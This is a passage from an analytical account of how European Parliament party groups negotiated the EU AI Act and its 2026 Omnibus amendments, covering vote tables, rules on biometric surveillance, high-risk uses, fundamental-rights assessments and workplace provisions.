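The EPP had no rapporteur in the lead committees, but two of its members wrote opinions for other committees, Voss for legal affairs and Eva Maydell for industry, according to the minutes of a joint meeting on 21 March 2022 (European Parliament, 2022). These were the only two advisory committees with exclusive powers over parts of the bill, so the lead committees had to accept their amendments on those parts. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that legal affairs had exclusive powers over transparency and human oversight. Voss, a centre-right member, therefore drafted Parliament's first position on human oversight, which every party family demanded.

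Some shadow rapporteurs were more active than others. At a joint meeting on compromise amendments on 26 October 2022, both Green shadows spoke, as did Złotowski for the ECR and members of the EPP, S&D and Renew. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list nobody from The Left or Identity and Democracy as present. This is weak evidence, because the public meeting lasted 46 minutes and the shadows did most of their bargaining in private, but it is consistent with the later votes, in which neither group was ever part of the deal.

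### Three thousand amendments

Benifei and Tudorache presented their draft on 11 May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, they wanted the broadest possible definition of AI and a longer list of high-risk uses. The additions included systems parties use to influence voters, systems intended for children, and software that can write informative or scientific articles. The last addition would have covered much of what ChatGPT did when it appeared six months later. Voss warned against hindering the development of AI, and Clune passed on complaints from industry and academics that the definitions were hard to interpret.

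Other members then tabled some 3,000 amendments, according to Agence Europe, while Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put the figure at more than 3,300. Both are probably right. The members' amendments are numbered from about 310, after the rapporteurs' own, so the higher figure seems to be the last number in the series.

Nobody has published a reliable total of the amendments each group tabled. CEPA's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Debate Heats Up*, an article by Luca Bertuzzi, says that every group tabled several hundred and that left and right contributed equally. Parltrack lists 491 for Voss, 368 for Konečná, 313 for Nicola Beer, a German liberal, and 272 for Kosma Złotowski (*272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*). These counts include amendments that members signed together and those they tabled in advisory committees, so they show little beyond how active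 each member was.

The Commission had defined AI by a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, that the Commission could update. Left-of-centre members preferred a broad definition that would not go out of date. The EPP wanted the OECD's definition because it would help Europe agree on rules with the United States. Some liberals held a view close to the EPP's. In the industry committee, Beer had proposed wording much like the OECD's, but with the list of techniques attached (Parltrack).

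Mangin reported for Agence Europe, in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, that the groups had settled on the OECD definition of AI by spring 2023. The EPP had got what it asked for, but the left had little reason to be unhappy because the definition is quite broad. It describes what a system does (produce predictions, recommendations or decisions) and lists no techniques. The final law uses a later version of the OECD definition.

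The dispute over which uses to list as high-risk was harder, because all the Act's main duties apply to listed uses. Conservative members wanted a shorter list and proposed removing credit scoring. They also wanted to let companies judge for themselves whether a system posed a significant risk, and to exempt them from some or all of the duties if they had reduced that risk. Greens wanted to add software that recommends media content, and systems used in health insurance, payments and debt collection. Konečná proposed covering systems that become risky only in combination (Parltrack).

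Under the compromise of April 2023, a system in a listed use would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Mangin, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*). Members would measure this by the severity, duration and likelihood of the possible harm. In return, the recommendation systems of very large online platforms went on the list (Agence Europe, *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*).

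The conservatives' half of this bargain survived more fully in the final law, which lets a company decide that its system poses no significant risk, provided that it documents and registers the decision and the system does not profile people. Negotiators removed platforms' recommendation systems from the high-risk list, but kept credit scoring and included health insurance, as the Greens had wanted. The Council had also asked for health insurance and for some way to exempt minor uses, so neither result can be credited to one party family alone. The rapporteurs' addition on influencing voters also survived.

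Liberals and conservatives wanted lower fines, and the conservatives also wanted a carve-out for small firms. The centre-left wanted higher fines and did not want authorities to consider a company's size. The top fine rose from 6% of worldwide turnover in the Commission's draft to 7% in the final law. But the centre-right won on company size, because the maximum fine for small firms is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while for larger companies it is the higher.

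Regulatory sandboxes, which allow testing under supervision, caused the least disagreement because the EPP, the social democrats, the Greens and the ECR had all praised them before. The Commission had let each country decide whether to set one up, a weakness that Lilkov of the Martens Centre criticised in 2021. Parliament's version required at least one per country, and so does the final law, which gives priority to small firms.

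Some proposals now look dated, such as the liberals' new article to bring the metaverse, including blockchain-based currencies, under the law. The Greens wanted the EU's data protection supervisor to oversee large companies. This failed, though left and right both favoured more investigative power for the EU. Parliament's 2023 text provided for an AI Office as an independent EU body, but the AI Office that exists today is a department of the Commission.

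### What happened to the Greens' demand on energy

The Green working group of 2016 wanted robots and AI to have a smaller ecological footprint, and in 2022 the Greens tabled what CEPA called strict environmental requirements. Konečná of The Left similarly asked for companies to document the resources their systems consumed (Parltrack). Voss, by contrast, described AI in one of his amendments as a tool for reaching carbon neutrality (Parltrack).

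Under the deal of April 2023, high-risk systems should comply with European environmental standards. Parliament's more detailed text of June required these systems to be able to record their energy use. It also required makers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build their products, to measure and reduce their energy consumption.

The trilogue removed the recording duty for high-risk systems. The final law instead requires makers of general-purpose models to state each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing power used. They must show this documentation to the AI Office on request but need not publish it, and most open-source models are exempt. The law also requires the Commission to ask standards bodies for ways to reduce energy use.

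On the day of the final vote, van Sparrentak said that the largest models would have to be more transparent about "how much energy they use" (Greens/EFA (2024)). This is true for regulators, but the public does not directly gain any information about what a chatbot consumes. The Greens' claim to credit is easier to defend than the size of their success, since they obtained one item in a documentation file, for a kind of AI that the 2021 draft had not covered.

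### The votes of 2023 and 2024

After several postponements, the committees had planned to vote on 26 April 2023. The groups reached their deal on 27 April, and the committees voted on 11 May. The one large exception to the deal was remote biometric identification, on which the EPP insisted on a separate vote.

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour in the committee vote, 7 against and 12 abstaining, while Parliament's press release from the same day gives 84 in favour. The plenary confirmed the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the text had not changed since the committee vote.

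Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in June, July, September and October, and reached agreement on 9 December after a final three-day round, much of it about police use of facial recognition and about general-purpose models. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining. The March figures come from the European Union's roll-call data, and the committee figures come from counting the names.

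| Group | Committees, 11 May 2023 | Plenary, 13 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26–2–1 | 153–1–4 |
| S&D | 23–0–0 | 129–0–1 |
| Renew | 14–0–3 | 80–2–7 |
| Greens/EFA | 11–0–0 | 58–6–0 |
| ECR | 3–1–1 | 38–8–13 |
| Identity and Democracy | 4–0–5 | 41–1–11 |
| The Left | 0–4–2 | 4–21–4 |
| Non-attached | 2–0–0 | 20–7–9 |
| Total | 83–7–12 | 523–46–49 |

The four groups that had agreed on the deal supplied 420 of the 523 votes in favour in March 2024, enough to pass the Act on their own.

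The EPP voted almost unanimously for the Act, but some of its members needed persuading. A week before the vote, Voss drew up a ten-point plan to make approval easier for his colleagues, explaining how the Commission could deal with the law's weak points when applying it (Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024)). The centre-right thus voted for the law while already planning to have it softened. Some members had already shown doubts in committee, where Andreas Schwab of Germany abstained and two Swedish members, Tomas Tobé and Arba Kokalari, voted against.

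The social democrats and liberals had written the law and mostly defended it as balanced. Benifei told the plenary in June 2023 that it would show the world how to "preserve our democracies and support innovation at the same time" (European Parliament, *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, 2023). Almost all the open doubt in the two groups came from liberals. Andrus Ansip, Dita Charanzová and the Dane Morten Løkkegaard abstained in committee, and Abir Al-Sahlani of Sweden voted for the text in committee but against the final law.

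Lagodinsky called the law a "quantum leap" for the Greens. He listed bans on certain practices, impact assessments and environmental obligations as their achievements, and admitted that the protection against facial recognition could have been stronger. Six members of the group voted against it.

The ECR's two negotiators liked the 2023 text for different reasons. Złotowski saw it as a good starting point for more changes in favour of innovation, and the group claimed credit for its provisions on research, small firms and sandboxes. Rooken, a Dutch member, praised its protection of citizens from facial recognition and hoped the Council would accept it (ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*). The Council largely rejected that protection, which may be why some of the 21 ECR members who voted against the final law or abstained did so. Polish members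 probably cast many of the group's 38 votes in favour, since none of the 44 Polish MEPs who took part opposed the law and only one abstained.

Identity and Democracy split by nationality in committee. Its French members voted in favour, while the Italians, a German and a Dane abstained. The Left was the only group with a majority against. It had wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and had already refused to support Parliament's text, and the final law gave it even less.

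The debate in Parliament changed less than the law did. Goldmann and Plümer found that the narratives about AI in parliamentary documents hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the recurring features were a belief that governments can govern AI, a call for coordinated rules and mostly positive portrayals of the actors involved. Official documents are usually compromises between groups, and compromise wording tends to be stable, so the finding is weaker evidence of what individual members thought. But it helps explain how four groups could add rules for a new kind of AI within a few months without reopening the rest of their bargain.

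### The AI Omnibus

The first serious test of that bargain came on 19 November 2025, 20 months after the vote, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI as part of a package of changes to digital laws. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. By then, the June 2024 election had moved Parliament to the right.

Committees again disputed who would lead on the amendments, and in December IMCO and LIBE won again (Bertuzzi 2025, *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*). This time the EPP got a rapporteur and the social democrats did not. IMCO's rapporteur was Kokalari, one of the two EPP members who had voted against the AI Act in committee in 2023, and LIBE's was Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. Kokalari told the plenary that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara said the same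 text extended some timelines and kept the law's architecture (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

The amendments of February 2026 showed a clear division between right and left. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, centrist and conservative members wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the law, while progressive groups wanted to strengthen enforcement and undo most of the Commission's changes. The committees still adopted a compromise on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*), and the plenary followed later that month by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions.

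In the March text, members moved the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They fixed the dates so that companies and campaigners would know when the duties began. For the right, the text allowed lighter duties for products that other EU laws already covered, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys (European Union). It also extended the concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and gave both priority access to a sandbox run by the AI Office (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). For the left and many liberals, it banned "nudifier" apps, which create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by producing such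 images.

The ECR backed this text in committee as a partial step forward. Its negotiator, Piotr Müller, complained that the compromise did too little for Europe's competitiveness and regretted that members had rejected an ECR amendment asking the Commission to keep records of its exchanges with large AI providers (ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*). The Greens might have made a similar demand for transparency.

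Talks with the Council were more difficult. One session broke down after 12 hours over how the AI Act should fit with the laws on particular products (MLex's *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*). The deal of 7 May removed the overlap only for machinery, with a promise of equal protection for health and safety. It also narrowed the term "safety component" so that AI that only assists a user is not automatically high-risk. The deal kept the new dates and the ban on nudifier apps, and extended the ban to AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

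The lead committees approved the provisional agreement on the digital omnibus by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026)). The plenary vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the votes by political group.

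| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Most of the votes lost between March and June were on the right. The EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens together have only about 450 seats, so well over 100 members from other groups must have voted for the March text. In June only 50 members from other groups voted in favour. The three groups to the right of the EPP account for 135 of the 174 abstentions, most likely because the lighter duties for regulated products had been dropped.

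Müller said the ECR would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Agence Europe). The ECR separately complained about the burden left on smaller businesses and said it would keep pushing, since it had already helped to shift the positions of parts of the EPP and Renew on migration (ECR Group, *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*). The Patriots tried to have the agreement rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The ECR's amendments never came to a vote because the compromise had a majority.

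Greens and The Left objected for the opposite reason. They saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but both welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. Most Greens voted for the text and most of The Left voted against, as in 2024. Greens who voted in favour accepted a 16-month delay to duties that their group had spent three years strengthening, in exchange for a ban that the Commission had not proposed.

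Renew also thought the simplification did not go far enough, but most of its members voted for their own rapporteur's deal. According to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*, the French delegations in Renew and the S&D largely abstained. These delegations are large enough to account for most of the abstentions in both groups. Only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voted in favour.

The same four groups that formed the 2024 coalition passed the change without needing other votes, but they were less committed to what they had agreed. The EPP, the largest group, now had the rapporteur and led the process. It secured a postponement of the law's central duties, which the social democrats accepted with only four votes against. But it could not get a general exemption for industry through the Council, and its partners on the left still added a prohibition. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to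 comply with the prohibition, exactly a year before the duties for hiring, credit and policing systems are due to begin.

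## Biometric surveillance and fundamental rights in the AI Act

Facial recognition in public places was the only subject on which the four groups behind the AI Act could not agree. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces, gait or other physical features with a database. Live identification happens as people pass a camera, so that the police can act at once. After-the-fact identification runs recorded footage through similar software hours or months later. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not remote identification, because the owner takes part and the phone compares the face with only one person's.

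A live facial recognition system has to scan everyone who passes, even when the police are looking for one person. Supporters therefore spoke of targeted searches and opponents of mass surveillance when describing the same systems. If cameras scan 100,000 people, including ten whom the police want, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. At least nine in ten alerts will concern the wrong person. False alarms are much rarer when the software compares faces with a single photograph instead of a list of thousands, so the case for the technology is strongest in the search for one missing child and weakest in a permanent search for everyone with an arrest warrant.

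### Four versions of the ban

The Commission, the Council and Parliament each wrote a different rule, and the negotiators settled on a fourth in December 2023.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use live identification in public | Police | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exceptions for live use | Victims of crime, including missing children; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 32 types of crime | The same, plus threats to critical infrastructure and suspects in other crimes with a maximum sentence of five years or more | None | Missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; suspects in 16 types of crime |
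| After-the-fact identification | Allowed as a high-risk use | Allowed as a high-risk use | Only for serious crimes, with a court's approval | Allowed as a high-risk use, in most cases with a court's or authority's approval |

The Commission took its 32 types of crime from the law on the European arrest warrant and required a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list includes trafficking in endangered plants, so *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society*, by the campaign network EDRi, objected that police could have put cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. The example was extreme, since a court would still have had to approve each use, but it showed how much the exceptions depended on the list. The EU's data protection supervisor also thought the draft too permissive. The final law halves the list, though it keeps environmental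 crime, and raises the sentence threshold to four years.

The Council's version was the loosest. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2023), some governments treated the police exceptions as non-negotiable in the talks with the European Parliament. Governments divided less clearly by party family than the groups in that Parliament did. The French president's party belonged to Renew, which opposed live facial recognition in the European Parliament. Yet the French parliament backed camera software for the Paris Olympics in March 2023 that would pick out gait and gestures, though not faces, as reported in The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023).

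Under the final Article 5, a police force can use live identification only if its country has passed a law allowing it. The force must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use and limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency, police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person, and may not base a decision that harms someone solely on a match.

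These conditions are much more detailed than the Commission's, and police use remains completely banned in any country that passes no law to allow it. But unlike Parliament's version, the ban does not cover private companies, so a shopping centre that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead.

### What each family asked for

The signatures in the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), prepared for the committee vote, show how isolated the EPP's negotiators were. The list does not print the wording of amendments, but it marks those that only delete a passage. Petar Vitanov and Brando Benifei of the S&D, Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens, Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left, and Dragoș Tudorache and Svenja Hahn of Renew signed amendments to delete the Commission's exceptions, as did Rob Rooken, one of the ECR's two negotiators.

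The EPP's Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune proposed new wording for the ban and for two of its exceptions. Three Swedish EPP members, Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, wanted to delete the ban. The Slovak EPP member Peter Pollák instead joined four liberals in asking to remove all the exceptions. The ECR was also split. Its other negotiator, Kosma Złotowski, sought to reword the exception for victims, delete the one for suspects and add a new one.

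In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, said that among abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours. He wanted Parliament to discuss how to "use AI to protect our citizens" as well as how to protect citizens from AI. Andreas Schwab added that others should respect the national experience of countries with a history of terrorism.

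Lenaers's figure is a strong argument for speed, and it exposes a weakness in Parliament's text, which allowed only court-approved searches of recorded footage. The figure is weaker evidence that facial recognition would save these children, because the police would have to know within three hours that a child was missing, obtain a photograph and have cameras in the right place.

Vitanov argued that the technology would miss the people it was meant to catch. He described a Pentagon test in which eight soldiers fooled a detection system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes, and concluded that "always the innocent will suffer". That system detected humans rather than recognising faces. The example is also a stronger argument against the exception for terrorists, who try to hide, than against the one for lost children, who do not. Benifei said that such cameras had no proven safety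 benefit and proven risks of error, especially for women, children and people who are not white.

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate in the Greens/EFA group, argued that exceptions could not be narrow. Courts are always looking for thousands of people, he said, so there would always be a reason to keep the cameras running. He put the share of false accusations at up to 99%, which the arithmetic above suggests is possible for a long watch list, but he gave no source. Rooken, from a very different political position, similarly argued that governments would begin with terrorists and missing children and then go on to other suspects.

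Liberals and Greens often invoked China and Russia. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens recalled that Russian police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP complained that colleagues used China to silence a debate about legitimate security concerns under European rule of law. His complaint has some force, because a judge's approval is a stronger safeguard in Spain than in China. But opponents also worried about future governments inside the EU. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country controlling the cameras.

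Cornelia Ernst of The Left wanted to ban live identification and also after-the-fact identification, without the exception for serious crime. Rooken also opposed both. Tudorache and Benifei had treated the two differently in Parliament's compromise, and Tudorache cited that difference in answering the EPP. He says in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) that the negotiators had considered security and therefore let police search recordings after a serious crime.

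### The EPP's amendments of June 2023

On 11 May 2023, committee members rejected the EPP's amendment to allow live biometric identification in exceptional cases. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, the group had obtained the exception for recorded footage in return, so its decision to table new amendments in early June surprised the other groups. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* describes this as the breakdown of an agreement not to table any.

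In the debate, Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he thought it right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had always said it wanted separate votes on two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism, and had asked for one in committee too. Both had a point. The April deal between the groups had left biometrics open for a separate vote in committee, but the EPP lost that vote and the other groups expected it to accept the result. Schwab also understated what his group was asking for, since its amendments covered a third exception, for suspects in serious crimes, which Lenaers mentioned in the same debate.

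On 14 June the plenary rejected all of them. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report a vote of 335 to 235 for the complete ban. A new recital saying that benefits such as children's safety could outweigh the risks failed by 233 votes to 327. The exception for missing people came much closer, failing by 268 votes to 300, according to The Irish Times.

None of these reports breaks the votes down by group, and HowTheyVote.eu's list of that day's separate votes gives neither totals nor sponsors. The EPP had fewer than 180 members at the time, so at least about 90 of the 268 votes must have come from elsewhere. Schwab had said that support went far beyond his group, and the debate suggests that some of it came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group and from liberals. Alessandro Panza, an Italian member of Identity and Democracy, urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism,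 and the Czech liberal Dita Charanzová said that it could help fight such crimes. Identity and Democracy was divided too. One of its members, Markus Buchheit of Germany's AfD, told The European Conservative that EPP members who supported live facial recognition were "Chinese CP-lite".

Benifei said the result gave Parliament "an even stronger position" in the talks with the Council. That claim was fair for the ban as a whole but doubtful for an exception for missing people, because Parliament was almost evenly split on it and negotiators for governments that wanted exceptions could see the vote totals.

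All three of the EPP's exceptions are now in the law in some form. The EPP would have lost without the Commission, which wrote the exceptions in 2021, and the Council, which insisted on them. Parliament's left and liberal majority got a shorter list of crimes and stricter conditions instead of the ban it wanted. The Greens' negotiators claimed to have "substantially" improved the Commission's proposal, which is accurate for the conditions, but the basic rule is still the Commission's.

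### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses software to estimate who will commit a crime, or where. The rapporteurs' first draft, in 2022, added a ban on such predictions about individuals, and Hahn and other liberals tabled an identical amendment. This was in line with Parliament's 2021 resolution on policing. In its June 2023 text, Parliament banned predictions based on profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, had campaigned for the ban since 2021, arguing that such systems discriminate. Its *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law* called the ban the first major one of its kind in the world.

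The final Article 5 bans predictions that a person will commit a crime only if they rest "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Software that supports a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime remains legal, and so do most systems that predict where crimes will occur. A police force can therefore often stay within the law by having an officer consider other evidence. In 2024, Greens/EFA carefully described the result as a ban in "certain instances of predictive policing".

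The same compromise shaped other bans. The law forbids companies and authorities to build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV, much as Parliament had asked. It also forbids systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, but lets police sort lawfully collected images.

These additions came mostly from the left and the liberals. In the voting list, van Sparrentak and her Green colleagues proposed 15 new points for the list of bans. The EPP's negotiators proposed none, and Pollák was the only member of the EPP group who signed any.

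### Emotion recognition, migration and borders

Emotion recognition software claims to infer feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals. Parliament voted to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and border management. Negotiators kept the ban for workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police and border guards may still use the software, which the Act classifies as high-risk. Lagodinsky had objected that the technique does not work, mocking the idea of a machine that could tell whether Manfred Weber, the EPP's chairman, was happy or angry. That objection applies equally to suspects and asylum seekers, but the final ban protects workers and students and leaves out the people over whom officials have most power.

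Parliament's own text disappointed campaigners most on migration. The headline of *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, described the June vote as a ban on dangerous surveillance "but not for migrant people at the borders". Aszódi, of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote that Parliament had missed a chance to protect some of those who would need it most. The ban covered emotion recognition at borders, but most other border uses stayed legal under the high-risk rules, so The European Conservative was wrong to report that members had banned AI for border security.

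Some members supported the critics. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, asked colleagues to stop "heartless automated migration decision-making", and Ernst said The Left would not accept any law that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. The adopted law treats AI as high-risk when it helps officials judge asylum claims or the risk posed by a traveller. Lagodinsky listed this among the strengths of the final text, but the Commission had already proposed it in 2021.

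Amnesty International disagreed with the negotiators about biometrics as a whole. Its adviser Mher Hakobyan welcomed Parliament's ban but argued that "no fixes, technical or otherwise" could make remote identification compatible with human rights law, according to Amnesty International. He also wanted the EU to ban the export of such systems. Every version of the law was weak on exports because it covered products sold or used in the EU and did little to restrict what European firms sold elsewhere.

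### National security

The Commission's proposal exempted AI made or used exclusively for military purposes from the Act's bans and duties. The Greens and The Left wanted to delete this exemption, as did the legal affairs committee, whose opinion Voss had drafted. Voss, Clune and Maydell, Złotowski, Rooken, several social democrats and the liberal Sophie in 't Veld each wanted to rewrite it.

The Council widened the proposed exemption for military AI to include defence and national security, and the final law kept this wording. The law does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private company operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to national governments, which have guarded it closely. The exemption is hard to apply in practice because many of the threats that justify live facial recognition, above all terrorism, can be treated as a matter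 for either policing or national security. An intelligence service that scans a crowd for national security purposes does not need the approval that Article 5 requires of the police.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Benifei told the plenary that the assessment organisations would make before using a high-risk system should depend on "the specific context of use". This filled a gap in the product safety approach, since only the organisation using the software knows, for example, that it will rank applicants for social housing in a poor district.

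The voting list shows that the idea had sponsors on both the left and the right. Six amendments would have added an article where Parliament later put the assessment, and each would have fallen if another had passed, which suggests that they dealt with the same subject. The signatories were Vitanov, Benifei and colleagues from the S&D; six Polish EPP members led by Krzysztof Hetman; Złotowski and Rooken, separately, for the ECR; and Kateřina Konečná for The Left. Without the wording, it is impossible to tell how strict each version was. But the list makes it hard to accept the Greens/EFA statement of June 2023 that fundamental rights safeguards for the use of AI were in the text "thanks to" their group. The Greens may have asked for the same thing in another part of the bill, and van Sparrentak certainly negotiated for it.

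Parliament's version required almost every organisation that used a high-risk system to carry out an assessment. The organisation had to describe the system's purpose, the people affected and the likely harm, especially to marginalised groups, and plan how to reduce that harm. If it could not find a way, it was not allowed to use the system. Larger organisations also had to notify the authorities, seek the views of equality bodies and representatives of the people affected, and give them six weeks to respond.

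Article 27 of the final law has much less force.

- It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private companies, including most employers, are exempt.
- The organisation must describe how it will use the system, who may suffer harm, how people will oversee it and what it will do if something goes wrong.
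- It must send the result to the national supervisory authority, but need not consult anyone outside.
- The article does not tell it to abandon a system whose risks it cannot reduce.

The Council's version contained no fundamental rights impact assessment, so its inclusion in the Act was a gain for Parliament. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) lists the assessments among the main advances of the June text, and members' failure to strengthen other provisions as a shortcoming. The final scope of the duty resembles Séjourné's 2020 proposal, but this does not prove that liberals prevailed, since governments and business lobbies also wanted a narrower duty.

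### Complaints and explanations

The 2021 draft gave people affected by AI no rights of their own. Parliament added four: to complain to a national authority, to go to court if the authority failed to act, to receive an explanation of a decision, and to join a collective action. Melchior said that the legal affairs committee had voted for the rights to an explanation and to recourse because decisions by AI "should never be final". Voss was the committee's rapporteur, so the EPP had at least accepted these rights before the left and the liberals defended them in the joint text. Parliament's additions also revived the right to redress that its 2020 ethics resolution had included and the Commission had left out.

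Van Sparrentak explained the Greens' concern for fundamental rights by citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. She said people should never again stand "empty handed against a computer".

When the European Union announced the final vote in March 2024, it promised people the right to complain and to receive "meaningful explanations". Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the law complain to the national authority, but it does not oblige the authority to give that person a decision, and lawmakers removed the separate right to take the authority to court. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that took a decision what role the AI system played and what the main reasons were. They can do so if the decision relied on a listed high-risk system,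 had legal or similarly serious effects, and in their view harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Consumer organisations can still bring collective actions.

For a parent in a case like the Dutch one, the explanation would probably be the most useful part, because it would show that a score had played a role, which many of those parents could not find out at the time. To overturn the decision, the parent would still have to go to a national court under national law.

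### What applies in December 2026

The bans in Article 5 and the conditions for live facial recognition have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ban on nudifier apps took effect this month. Authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, people have been able to complain under Article 85, and companies have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them.

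The AI Omnibus postponed most of the remaining rules to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require police to get approval for after-the-fact identification, though national law may. The high-risk rules for emotion recognition by police and for asylum decisions will also start on that date, as will the requirement for an impact assessment. Police already need an assessment for live identification, because Article 5 makes it a condition. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it depends on the list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the rules for that list apply. Existing AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

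## Work and human oversight in the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act exempts most private employers from assessing how their AI affects fundamental rights, so workers depend mainly on four other provisions. These classify software for hiring and managing people as high-risk, ban emotion recognition at work, require employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, and let member states adopt stronger protections for workers. The social democrats wrote more about work than any other party family, but they can claim credit for only part of this.

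### What workers got, and from whom

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Software for promotion, dismissal, monitoring and allocating tasks | High-risk | High-risk, but task allocation only if based on behaviour or personal traits | As in Parliament's text |
| Emotion recognition at work | Allowed if people know about it | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
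| Workers' representatives | No rule | Employers must consult them | Employers must inform them |
| Stricter national rules to protect workers | No clause | Allowed | Allowed |

The Commission called the use of AI in recruitment high-risk in its White Paper of February 2020, nine months before the S&D Group published its priorities on AI. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's statement *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act*, the Commission's draft "did not include any rules on the use of AI in the workplace". That is too harsh, since the maker of a program that sorts CVs would have had to meet all the high-risk duties. But nearly all of those duties fell on the maker, and the draft gave workers no rights they could enforce against their employer.

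The final wording on task allocation is narrower than the Commission's. It covers a program that reserves the best shifts for the fastest warehouse workers, but not a dispatch program that sends the nearest free driver. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that some management software also falls outside the law because it does not meet the definition of AI. One example is a scheduling program that only follows rules written by a person.

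The ban on emotion recognition came from Parliament, although the EU's data protection authorities had asked for one in June 2021. Parliament's text of June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024) added the authorities' joint opinion to the law's formal references. The Greens had proposed the longest list of new bans and the EPP's negotiators had proposed none, so the left has the strongest claim to credit for this one. Employers may no longer use software to judge whether a call-centre agent's voice sounds friendly enough. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so devices that warn sleepy lorry drivers remain legal.

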